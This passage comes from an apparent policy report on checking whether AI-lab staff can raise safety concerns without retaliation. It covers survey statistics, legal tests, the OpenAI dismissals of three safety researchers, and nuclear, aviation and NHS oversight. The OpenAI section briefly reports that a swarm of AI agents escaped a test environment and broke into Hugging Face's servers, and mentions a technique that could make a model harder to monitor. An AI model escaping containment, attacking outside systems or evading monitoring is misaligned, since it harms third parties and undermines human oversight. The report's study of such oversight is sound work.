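The log also omits people who only told a manager. Some of them will be counted among the "colleagues who didn't report", which makes retaliation look smaller. Suppose 20 of the 200 colleagues had raised a concern informally, and 20% of those left, compared with 5% of the rest. The colleagues' exit rate would then be 6.5%, not 5%. Launch-review minutes and comments on test reports can help identify some informal reporters.

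### What reporters say happened to them

Surveys can also reach people who raised concerns informally, and the retaliation rates they produce are often high. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's surveys of US employees, 44% of people who had reported misconduct in 2017 said they suffered retaliation, and 79% did in 2020. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, found in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) that about a third of government staff who had been identified as the source of a report perceived reprisals or threats.

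These figures aren't estimates for AI labs. They mostly concern misconduct such as fraud, waste and harassment, and respondents had to judge their managers' motives. Managers probably didn't become almost twice as likely to retaliate in three years, so some of the rise from 44% to 79% may reflect changes in who answered or in what they counted as retaliation. Surveys of current employees also miss people who were fired, which lowers the measured rate.

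The biggest weakness of these rates is the lack of a comparison group. Many people who never report anything also get a disappointing rating or lose a project. The questionnaire proposed earlier includes matching questions about a technical disagreement for people without a safety concern, and their answers can be the baseline. If 36% of those who raised a safety concern report a loss afterwards, compared with 20% of those who argued about a technical matter, the gap to explain is 16 percentage points.

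### Why the numbers are usually too small

Even a perfectly matched comparison will often miss retaliation, because few people report in any year. Suppose 5% of staff normally leave each year and 40 people reported a concern. On average, two would leave even if nobody were punished. Five or more would leave by chance about 5% of the time, so an assessor might treat five exits as the threshold for concern.

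| True exit rate among reporters | Expected exits | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no effect) | 2 | 5% |
| 10% (double) | 4 | 37% |
| 15% (triple) | 6 | 74% |

If reporting a concern doubled the risk of leaving, the assessor would reach the threshold only 37% of the time, so a result below the threshold is weak evidence that the lab is fair. If the assessor first thought the lab was equally likely to be fair or to double the risk, such a result would raise the chance that it is fair only from 50% to about 60%. To detect a doubling about 80% of the time, the assessor would need records of roughly 160 people who reported concerns, which would take four years to collect at this lab.

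A small average penalty is no easier to detect when it comes from large penalties to a few people. If one reporter in ten lost a full rating point because of the report, the average would fall by 0.1, and the rating comparison above would miss that drop about nine times in ten. Testing more outcomes makes false alarms more likely. With five independent outcomes and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a fair lab has a 23% chance of failing at least one test, so the assessor should choose the main outcome before seeing the data.

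A statistical comparison can't show whether the company punished a particular person, so an assessor has to read the case files to find out. If six people who raised concerns leave when only two were expected to, the comparison doesn't show which of the six the company punished. If only two leave, as expected, both may still have lost their jobs because they spoke up.

### Reading the case files

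The assessor should review every dismissal and demotion of staff known to have reported a safety concern, along with a sample of similar decisions about people who never reported one. One reviewer can read the case files with all mention of the reports removed and judge whether the stated reason justifies the outcome. If this reviewer rates the decisions about reporters as harsher, knowing who had reported can't have influenced the rating.

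The obvious place to start is the time between the report and the penalty. California law presumes retaliation if a penalty follows within 90 days of a protected report, and the employer can rebut that by giving a legitimate reason. But a short gap means less when someone raises concerns constantly, because any dismissal would come soon after a concern. It also helps to know when and why the company began investigating the person. An investigation that began before anyone heard the concern is good evidence for the company.

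Next, the assessor should establish who knew about the report. A manager can't punish someone for a report unless the manager, or someone who influenced the manager, knew about it. An executive may sign a dismissal in good faith based on an account from the manager whom the employee criticised, so the assessor needs to trace who proposed the investigation and who chose the evidence.

Past disciplinary records show whether the company treated someone who raised a concern more harshly than others. Suppose that 20 people broke the same rule over three years and the lab dismissed five, including all three who had criticised a launch. If criticism made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the five is only about 1%. The critics' breaches might have been worse, so the assessor should compare the details. Undiscovered breaches are harder to account for, since a company that searches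 only its critics' messages will miss breaches by other staff.

Adding detail to a company's explanation for a penalty is normal, but replacing the explanation suggests that the first reason didn't hold up or wasn't the real one. The best evidence of the actual reason is what decision-makers wrote before the person complained about the penalty.

The assessor should read the rule as it stood on the day of the alleged breach and find out how people applied it. A company can rewrite a policy after a dismissal and then truthfully describe the new version as clear. If the old version was vague and managers routinely approved the same conduct, the employee had little reason to think it was forbidden.

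### The "contributing factor" test

Several US whistleblower laws, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud and California's SB 53, use a two-step test that allows for an employer having more than one motive. The employee must first show that the protected report was a contributing factor in the penalty, meaning that the decision was at least partly due to it. The employer can then win only by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same penalty without the report.

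In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't have to prove that the employer acted with "retaliatory intent". The law's test is also easier for employees to meet than the "but-for" standard in some other employment laws, which requires them to prove that the penalty wouldn't have happened without the complaint.

Suppose an engineer copies restricted files and also objects to a launch. The usual penalty for copying the files is a warning, but the lab dismisses the engineer after an executive calls them "difficult" because of the objection. The objection contributed to the decision, and the lab will struggle to show that it would have dismissed someone who copied the files without objecting. If the lab has instead dismissed everyone who copied such files, it will probably win, even if the executive was glad that the engineer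 left.

The second step is the question that opened this section, and the law requires the employer to answer it because the employer holds the records. An assessor can likewise ask the company for comparable cases and record any refusal. But the assessor's question is broader than a court's, because a court has to decide whether the law protected the report. A lab that punishes someone for an honest warning about a legal launch has imposed a penalty even if the law didn't protect the warning.

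### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni shows how much this kind of review can learn from public evidence. The dismissals followed a security failure in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. Korbak was the technical contact at OpenAI for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

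OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October and told reporters that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and that it had uncovered a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that all three broke its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denies that it was punishing dissent. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, which OpenAI gave to journalists, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

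The researchers give a different account in their letter of 8 October and in posts on X. Each describes a separate reason for the dismissal.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time | His messages to METR and the instructions he had received |
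| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and worked with board members and executives | The material he shared and any approvals |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to end it, and reported an accidental click within minutes | Access logs and IT requests |

Neither side appears to dispute that Korbak's job involved talking to METR, or that all three researchers had recently spoken publicly about AI risk. The researchers also acknowledge some of the conduct behind the alleged reasons for the dismissals. Balesni shared material with outsiders, and Wang opened an email that wasn't meant for her. They dispute whether this broke any rule and whether OpenAI would have dismissed other people for it.

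The timing of the dismissals fits both OpenAI's account and the researchers'. OpenAI dismissed the three within about three weeks of their posts in September, which supports the researchers. But on 1 September The Information had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. A leak like that gives a company an ordinary reason to look for people who share information. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source and point out that the article undermined their own work. OpenAI's account would be more plausible if it opened its inquiry the day after the article, and less plausible if it did so the day after Balesni's post.

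The fact that all three were outspoken about safety is weaker evidence of punishment than it seems. People who work with outside evaluators are more likely than most staff to care about AI risk and to handle sensitive information when dealing with outsiders. A crackdown aimed only at information sharing could therefore catch several critics. Hundreds of other OpenAI employees signed the July petition on pacing AI development, so if OpenAI was punishing staff for voicing concern publicly, it punished very few of them.

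It is mostly settled who knew about the public posts, since anyone could read them. Nobody outside the company knows what the three had objected to internally, or who made the decision. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him.

OpenAI had already dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Dismissal therefore wasn't a new penalty for such conduct, but Aschenbrenner's case is a poor baseline because he had also worked on safety and disputes the company's reasons. CNN (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had also dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company accused her of sexual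 discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

Wang has suggested that OpenAI had pushed out other people in suspicious circumstances before her and her colleagues. But a list of dismissed critics can't establish a pattern unless we also know how many critics stayed and how many other people OpenAI dismissed. The most useful comparison would be with employees who mishandled similar information but had never voiced criticism.

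OpenAI's public explanation hasn't clearly shifted. It cited mishandled information on both dates and mentioned a "pattern of misconduct" from the first day. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said on 1 October that the violations included work involving an outside evaluator, which is compatible with its later statement that the violations went beyond that work. But these statements don't match what Korbak says OpenAI told him in private, which was that his communication with METR was the only reason. He says the company offered no details and put nothing in writing. When Forlini asked OpenAI about the dismissals, it didn't link them to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. A written reason from the day of each dismissal would show whether the explanations differ.

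The rule the researchers allegedly broke may matter most. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". Dated copies of those policies could largely settle the disagreement. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI didn't directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three researchers had broken.

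A reviewer would need three more things besides the records in the table:

- the investigation file, showing what started the inquiry, whose messages OpenAI searched, and whether it put each allegation to the person concerned;
- disciplinary records for everyone who mishandled comparable information in recent years;
- messages among the decision-makers, including any that mention the researchers' posts or objections.

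Korbak and colleagues mention rumours that someone shared a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised this with them. If the memo played a part in OpenAI's decision, the company decided without hearing their side. That would be a serious flaw in the process, but it wouldn't prove that the motive was retaliation.

The reviewer should reach a separate conclusion about each person. OpenAI might have had good grounds to dismiss Wang but not Korbak, or the reverse. A third possibility, besides fair dismissal and retaliation for raising concerns, is that OpenAI wanted less contact with outside evaluators and dismissed people who had more of it than senior leaders liked. Whether that counts as a penalty for speaking up depends on whether the researchers were passing on concerns or just answering METR's questions.

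METR shouldn't carry out this review, because its own communications are part of the dispute. Bot Mutiny found no outside review of either side's account by 11 October, and no findings from such a review appear to be public as of early December 2026. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI retaliated. OpenAI holds most of the records that would show this, so its silence about the specific policies should count somewhat against it. However, an employer may also say little because of privacy or the risk of a lawsuit.

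### Measuring the effect on everyone else

A dismissal can silence colleagues whether or not it was fair, because they respond to what they think happened. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". If her former colleagues believe this, they may keep quiet even if OpenAI's files would justify dismissing her. An assessor can measure whether staff have become less willing to speak up without determining whether the dismissal was fair.

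The assessor first has to separate a chilling effect from ordinary deterrence. If a lab dismisses someone for leaking secrets and other people stop leaking secrets, the rule is working. The harm comes when staff also stop doing things that the rules allow. A short test can show the difference. The assessor describes several actions, some permitted and some forbidden, and asks whether the respondent would take them:

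- telling an executive that a safeguard sometimes fails;
- answering an approved evaluator's question about a test;
- posting a personal view on AI risk;
- sending an outsider an unredacted internal report.

Staff's willingness to send the unredacted report could fall from 10% to 2% without cause for concern, but a fall from 80% to 50% in their willingness to answer the approved evaluator would mean they had become afraid to do their jobs. Asking about each action separately also shows which ones staff are afraid to take. After OpenAI's dismissals, for example, staff might feel free to argue with their managers but not to talk to METR.

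To estimate how much silence a dismissal caused, the assessor can compare the groups most likely to feel threatened with everyone else. Suppose the silence rate rises from 30% to 50% among staff who work with outside evaluators, and from 30% to 35% among other staff. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 15 points. This may be an underestimate, because other staff have probably heard about the dismissal too. If each survey includes 60 people from each group who had a concern, the margin of error is about 24 points, which makes the result useless by itself. With 300 people, it is about 11 points. Few labs have that many people working with outside evaluators, so most assessors will need other evidence.

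The period a survey question covers also has to fit the event. A question about the past 12 months, asked one month after a dismissal, mostly covers the time before it. The assessor should instead ask about the past month or quarter and compare the answers with those from an earlier survey that used the same wording. Asking "Did you stay silent because of the dismissals?" can't replace this comparison, because it is a leading question.

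If a lab had no earlier survey, the assessor can use its dated records to count written objections in launch reviews, critical questions at company meetings and messages to approved evaluators in the 12 weeks before and after staff lost their jobs. The assessor should exclude those staff from both counts. Otherwise, if three of them had made 12 of the 60 objections in the first period, the total would drop to 48 even if nobody else's behaviour changed.

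The assessor should be cautious about small counts here too. A fall from 60 objections to 40 would happen by chance only about one time in 20, but a fall from 15 to 10 could easily happen by chance. Fewer launches also mean fewer chances to object, so the assessor should divide the number of objections by the number of decisions. Objections may even increase if angry colleagues speak up in protest. If the share of anonymous questions grows while the total stays stable, people could still have the same worries but no longer want to put their names to them.

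How long the effect lasts matters as much as its size. Repeating the questions after three, six and 12 months would show whether staff regain their confidence and whether the company's response helped. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. If OpenAI did so in some teams before others, an assessor could check whether permitted contact with outside groups recovered sooner in those teams.

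## How nuclear, aviation and health authorities check it

An AI regulator could use methods from older industries to find out whether lab staff can speak up. US nuclear inspectors interview power plant workers about raising concerns, an expert panel examined Boeing on Congress's orders, and England's National Health Service (NHS) asks its whole workforce every year. All three have published enough to show how their checks work and, in some cases, how they went wrong.

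### What nuclear inspectors ask

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors. It expects each plant to have a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation. This expectation dates from the 1990s. After people questioned how well it dealt with retaliation, the NRC set up a review team in 1993 and issued a policy statement in 1996. NRC regulations forbid retaliation, but the broader expectation about the work environment is policy, and the NRC's 2005 guidance on it didn't require companies to take any specific action.

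The NRC issued its current procedure for assessing a plant's safety culture in April 2025. Inspectors use it when performance problems have prompted a special inspection. They ask workers whether they would raise a safety concern and what would make them hesitate. Then they ask where the worker would take a concern, without suggesting answers, so that a worker who has never heard of the plant's confidential reporting programme won't name it just to be agreeable. For each route, inspectors ask whether the worker has used it, whether it dealt with the problem and, if not, what the worker did next. If inspectors know of an incident that may have frightened people, they ask about that too.

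Inspectors compare these answers with documents and what they see. They can ask for redacted performance reviews, the basis for managers' bonuses, and disciplinary decisions from the past two years. They can also ask what the company did to keep those decisions from frightening other staff. When they observe meetings, they use a checklist to record whether anyone raised a concern with a superior and whether the superior's response was "open and non-defensive".

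When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses a company's safety culture, at least two assessors must examine each aspect independently, using at least two methods. The NRC picks focus group members at random so that managers can't choose only contented staff. It doesn't run its own survey, but it checks the company's survey for leading questions, an unrepresentative sample, or managers who stayed in the room while staff answered.

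The procedure also allows a detailed study of one event, such as a high-profile disciplinary action, through interviews, documents and observation. This would suit a case like OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. The NRC warns that the results apply only to the event studied, and that later events can distort people's memories of it.

### Using complaints to decide where to look

Nuclear workers can also take concerns straight to the NRC, which calls them allegations. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 counts 261, compared with 268 the year before. The agency treats an unusually high number from one site as a reason to investigate, with a higher threshold for larger sites. The median reactor site had three allegations in 2024, which gives these thresholds:

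| Site | Threshold | Allegations needed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor, or fewer than 800 people | More than 2.25 × the median | 7 |
| Two reactors, or 800 to 1,000 people | More than 3 × the median | 10 |
| Three reactors, or more than 1,000 people | More than 4.5 × the median | 14 |

The calculation counts only allegations from current and former workers, contractors and anonymous sources, because these people might have gone to the NRC after they stopped trusting the company's own channels.

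Allegations crossed the thresholds at two sites, but inspectors found a poor climate for raising concerns at only one of them. At Quad Cities in Illinois, allegations rose by 267%, which is consistent with an increase from 3 to 11. Inspectors spoke to 179 people there and judged the climate adequate. At St. Lucie in Florida, allegations rose by 400%. Inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors, and found that most operators would not raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. The inspectors blamed the behaviour of senior managers.

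The NRC received six complaints of discrimination (its term for retaliation) about St. Lucie that year and substantiated none of them. A third of the people who complained chose not to pursue their complaints. People in a department can therefore be too frightened to speak even when investigators can't prove that anyone was punished. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the discrimination complaints it received nationwide in 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open.

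Workers who are afraid to raise concerns may not contact the regulator either, so the NRC also asks during routine inspections whether workers feel free to speak up, including at plants with few allegations.

### Letters, orders and closed reactors

When the NRC finds that workers are afraid to speak up and that the company needs to act, it usually sends a "chilling effect letter". It sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) about its Watts Bar plant, published as *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016). Allegations and inspections had led the agency to review the plant in late 2015. It concluded that operators feared retaliation and didn't think TVA was addressing their concerns. It also worried that people outside the control room were putting pressure on the operators inside.

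The NRC gave TVA 30 days to produce a plan. Among other things, the plan had to explain:

- how TVA would keep performance acceptable in the meantime;
- how people independent of the operations department would assess the problem;
- whether other departments had the same problem;
- how TVA would measure whether its remedies worked.

TVA also had to review how well its existing reporting programmes had worked. The NRC made the letter public and asked TVA to tell its workforce about it promptly.

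TVA did not solve the problem quickly, despite the publicity and the deadline. It was already under an NRC order about the work climate at its plants when the letter arrived. The Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant* describes a mediation session in June 2017, a further order with a long list of corrective actions, and a public progress meeting in October 2018. After the 2017 order, NRC investigators also reported apparent violations in which TVA dismissed workers who had raised concerns.

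The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can require a company to hire an independent overseer. The best-known example is Millstone, a nuclear plant in Connecticut. *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, describes a $2.1 million fine and an October 1996 order to hire an overseer. The overseer, whom the NRC had to approve, monitored how the company handled employees' safety concerns. Oversight was to continue until the company's performance showed it had corrected the problem. This gave the NRC continuing evidence of whether the company was improving, which a single inspection can't provide.

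A regulator can apply even more pressure by keeping a reactor shut. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin’ at the NRC*, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had replaced a damaged reactor head and finished its other repairs by late 2003. The NRC still kept the reactor shut until spring 2004 because the company had not done enough to restore its safety culture. The owner lost electricity sales during those months, which gave managers a strong financial reason to improve the culture.

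A May 2025 executive order directs the NRC to speed up licensing and revise its regulations, according to the agency's Office of the Inspector General. It is not yet clear how this will affect the NRC's checks on whether workers can speak up.

### The regulator's own staff

Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can formally disagree with the agency in two ways. They can refuse to endorse a document while the agency is preparing it, which is called non-concurrence, or file a "differing professional opinion" against an established position. The agency must then formally evaluate the objection. An AI lab could adopt similar procedures for launch decisions, but the NRC's experience suggests that staff may be afraid to use them.

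*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports results from a 2015 survey of staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). About 68% said they could raise any concern without fear, just short of the 70% that the Future of Life Institute asks of AI labs. The survey also found that 20% had heard of a negative reaction to someone who spoke up. *NRC and Safety Culture*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes a focus group in which one employee said of filing a differing opinion, "it's a black mark if I am not successful".

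In January 2018, the NRC circulated an internal study of reprisals by a former manager of both programmes. It released a copy with the employees' survey answers blacked out. Utility Dive reported that, in a leaked version, some employees said they had missed promotions because they used the programmes. They may be wrong about the reason.

The Union of Concerned Scientists compares survey results from the NRC and the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. At the NRC, 69% of staff were willing to use the two dissent programmes, while 70% of Davis-Besse workers felt free to raise concerns with management. Filing a formal objection takes more courage than talking to a manager, so similar percentages could mean the NRC has a better climate. Third parties conducted both surveys, which made it harder for managers to choose flattering questions.

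The NRC has kept checking through its Office of the Inspector General, whose *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) covered about 2,800 employees and used an outside firm that had worked with the agency for over 20 years. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), the dissent procedures were still on the agenda when former commissioners, senior leaders and staff met in June 2025 to discuss the agency's culture.

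### The expert panel on Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. In 2020, Congress ordered an expert review of safety management at companies that design and build large airliners and certify some of their own work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In practice, the review covered Boeing, and its findings appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

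From March 2023 to February 2024, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed over 100 policies and procedures, and studied seven existing surveys by Boeing and two trade unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees. The Boeing interviewees came from six locations and ranged from production workers to a board member. Using the unions' surveys was sensible because workers may tell a union things they would hide from their employer.

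Boeing's written procedures for managing safety matched international and FAA frameworks, but many employees couldn't explain what the procedures were for or how they worked. The documents were complex and kept changing. Employees understood the procedures for reporting concerns just as poorly.

| What Boeing had put in place | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Speak Up, a confidential online reporting portal launched in 2019 | Staff distrusted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers |
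| Several reporting systems | Staff didn't know which to use or when |
| A formal system for tracking safety risks | Concerns that staff told managers didn't consistently reach it |
| Investigations of reported concerns | A manager could investigate a report from within their own reporting chain |
| New reporting lines for staff who certify aircraft for the FAA | Some of these staff still reported to their old supervisors |

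These certification staff have a particularly difficult job because their decisions can delay their own employer's aircraft. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated opportunities to retaliate against them, especially in decisions about pay and the order of layoffs. Some said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers' behaviour changed or they received new assignments they hadn't requested. Boeing supplied none of the data the panel requested on whether the protections worked.

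The panel depended on Boeing in several ways. It sent requests through two company contacts, and Boeing handled the interview logistics. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Panel members also signed confidentiality agreements with Boeing and the FAA, which kept proprietary information out of the public report and stopped them from using assistants to go through the documents. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the evidence behind the panel's conclusions. The panel also seldom reported how many interviewees held a particular view, so repeating the exercise would not show precisely how much had changed.

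The panel made 53 recommendations, including a more independent investigation process, timely feedback to people who report concerns, and regular assessments by outside professionals. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) states that the agency agreed with all of them and was tracking their completion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) obtained the results of another survey, from May 2024, in which only 47% of responding Boeing employees gave a favourable answer to the statement that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. The other 53% may include people who gave a neutral answer, so the result doesn't show that most teams lowered their standards.

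### The NHS Staff Survey

The NHS surveys far more people than the NRC or the Boeing panel interviewed, but in much less depth. The NHS (2026) invited more than 1.5 million employees in England to take part in its 2025 survey, and 766,285 (49%) replied. All 206 NHS trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services) must take part, but individual staff can decline. The survey has two pairs of questions that distinguish fear of speaking up from the belief that speaking up would change nothing.

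| Share of staff who agree | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.2% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| I am confident my organisation would address that concern | 59.5% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| I feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns me | 62.1% | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| If I did, I am confident my organisation would address it | 49.8% | 49.5% | 47.6% |

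All four results were the lowest in five years. The charity Patient Safety Learning points out that more than 280,000 respondents did not agree that they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, including those who neither agreed nor disagreed.

More staff feel secure raising a concern about clinical practice (71.1%) than are confident that their organisation would address it (55.5%), so at least 15.6% feel secure but lack that confidence. Results also differ widely between types of trust. In 2025, 69.8% of staff at community trusts felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, compared with 54.5% at ambulance trusts.

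With about 750,000 replies from trusts, chance can't explain a fall of 1.5 percentage points. But half the workforce didn't reply, so the true share of all staff who felt safe to speak up could be anywhere from about 30%, if none of the non-respondents did, to about 81%, if all of them did. The change between years is more reliable than the share in any one year, provided similar people reply each time.

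The survey also asks whether people report problems, though not safety concerns. Among staff who had experienced harassment, bullying or abuse at work, 54.9% said that they or a colleague had reported it, up from 48.9% in 2021. Over the same period, the share who felt safe to speak up fell. Much of the harassment came from patients and the public, and it may be easier to report a patient than a manager. Even so, the two trends show that fewer staff may say they feel safe even while reporting rises.

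Staff who don't want to talk to their manager can take a concern to a Freedom to Speak Up guardian, someone in their organisation whose job is to help people raise concerns. The National Guardian's Office leads and trains the guardians and collects figures on their cases. The government has decided to abolish the office, as the research charity Picker notes in its comments on the 2025 survey. Guardians work for individual organisations, so they can continue without it. But they would lose a national body that is independent of the employers they challenge, while staff confidence is falling.

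### Whether good scores predict safety

None of the three systems has shown that a good score on speaking up predicts fewer accidents or less harm to patients. The NHS briefing reports trends in staff opinion but doesn't compare them with deaths or injuries. NHS England's *NHS Staff Survey in England* explains that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, uses the results to help decide "who, where and what to inspect". Using the scores this way is reasonable even if they are only a rough guide.

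Suppose 20 of the 206 trusts have a serious hidden safety problem, and 10 of those 20 are among the 41 lowest-scoring trusts. Inspectors who visited those 41 would find a problem in about one in four, compared with one in ten if they chose trusts at random, but they would miss the other 10. A survey that good would help them decide where to go first, but it couldn't show that a high-scoring trust was safe.

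The NHS results give another reason for caution, because services with similar scores on speaking up can differ widely in other ways that matter to patients. About the same share of staff feel safe to speak up at specialist hospital trusts (65.5%) and mental health trusts (64.7%). But 87.7% of staff at the specialist trusts would be happy with the standard of care if a friend or relative needed treatment, compared with 63.4% at the mental health trusts. The two kinds of trust do very different work, and staff opinion is an imperfect measure of care.

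In nuclear power, safety ratings vary too little to provide a good test. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* states that 90 of the 95 reactors in the NRC's oversight programme reached its highest performance category for 2025. According to an article reposted as Three Mile Island Alert's *Florida nuclear plant workers were too afraid to report safety concerns*, inspectors had found a chilled environment at St. Lucie, but the plant's owner told journalists that it had the top rating for safety performance. The NRC had also found no serious safety violations at Watts Bar when it sent its letter in 2016. The ratings can't show whether the fear had not yet affected safety at these plants or the problems that frightened workers kept to themselves had not yet come to light.

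### Reviews that missed the problem

St. Lucie passed one check and failed another in the same year. During a routine inspection completed in June 2024, inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection and concluded that staff felt free to raise concerns. They interviewed nobody from operations, so they could not have learned how operators felt, however many people they interviewed in the other departments. A random sample of 12 would not have been much better. If operators made up 15% of the workforce, such a sample would have included about two of them on average, and about one sample in seven would have included none.

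The routine inspection did produce one warning sign, which was that most of the 12 were reluctant to use the plant's confidential programme for nuclear safety concerns. The inspectors' conclusion could still be true of those departments, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the whole plant.

At the Watts Bar nuclear plant, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) interfered with a review by outside investigators that was supposed to be independent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* recounts what TVA's inspector general found. Staff of TVA's employee concerns programme removed the phrase "chilled work environment" from the investigators' report and wrote its executive summary, which called the environment "degraded" instead. One investigator said TVA managers disliked his conclusion that they had contributed to the problem, and he was not invited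 to later briefings.

The FAA put too much weight on procedures when it assessed Boeing. In 2020 it accepted the safety management system of Boeing's commercial aircraft business as meeting the intent of the relevant rules. The panel later agreed that the procedures followed the right frameworks, but a system can't reveal staff concerns if staff don't understand or trust it. After the panel's report, the Senate Commerce Committee published a statement calling for a mandatory system "with teeth".

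### Comparing the three systems

| | NRC | Boeing panel | NHS Staff Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking | Government inspectors | Experts selected by the FAA | A national survey centre, for NHS England |
| Whether the organisation can refuse | No, inspection is a condition of its licence | Congress ordered the review, but the panel relied on Boeing's cooperation | No, trusts must take part |
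| What the public can see | Complaint counts by site and letters about chilled workplaces | Findings, without proprietary evidence | Results for each organisation |
| What can follow a bad result | Orders, fines, a reactor that stays shut | Recommendations, which the FAA tracks | An inspection |

The NRC has by far the strongest powers, but doesn't always use them. Its inspectors confirmed a chilled environment at St. Lucie in 2024, yet it sent no chilling effect letters that year and relied on follow-up inspections instead. In March 2025, inspectors spoke to 29 people there, most of them from operations, and found no new problems. The lighter approach may have worked, or operators may not yet have trusted anyone enough to report problems.

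The three systems differ in what they publish about individual workplaces. A nurse can look up her own trust's survey results and compare them with those of a nearby trust. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* lists by site the retaliation complaints that were plausible enough to investigate, up to June 2026. Most sites have only one or two a year, so the list is of little use for ranking them. A Boeing engineer can read the panel's assessment of the company as a whole but can't find a score for their own site.

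The NHS survey is the best of the three for tracking change, because most of its questions stay the same every year. The NRC's interviews are better for understanding what has gone wrong. A regulator could use an annual survey to choose which teams to examine, then send in interviewers with the power to order changes if they found that staff were afraid to raise concerns.

### What an AI regulator lacks

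AI labs have no agreed standard for judging whether staff can speak up. NRC inspectors use a published list of cultural traits with sample questions for each, and every NHS trust uses the same questionnaire. The closest equivalent for AI is the Future of Life Institute's 70% benchmark, but it has no legal force, so each lab can choose the questions that suit it.

A regulator also needs people on site. The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and each reactor receives thousands of hours of inspection. Inspectors who are there every week can notice when a team has stopped asking questions, and workers can get to know them before they have a concern to raise. None of the AI laws described earlier stations government inspectors in a lab. Outside groups get access when a company grants it, as METR did to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

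The largest gap is in the law. A lab could comply with California's SB 53 and still have a team like the operators at St. Lucie, because the law requires an anonymous reporting channel but doesn't make the company responsible for whether staff feel able to use it. Nuclear law isn't much more explicit about workplace climate, but the NRC can put conditions on a reactor's licence or refuse to let it restart. US developers don't need a licence to train or release an AI model, so an AI regulator has no licence to restrict or withhold. Congress or a state could still require labs to maintain a climate in which staff can raise concerns, and let the regulator order an independent overseer for labs that fail to do so, as the NRC did at Millstone.

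## Running an outside audit at an AI lab

US regulators have no power to station inspectors in an AI lab, so an outside auditor has to negotiate access with the company it will examine. The terms largely determine what the auditor can learn. If managers choose the interviewees or find out what they said, frightened staff will probably tell the auditor no more than they tell their managers.

Some labs already let outsiders examine their models. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. These programmes are the best evidence of the terms a lab will accept.

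### What embedded assessors examine

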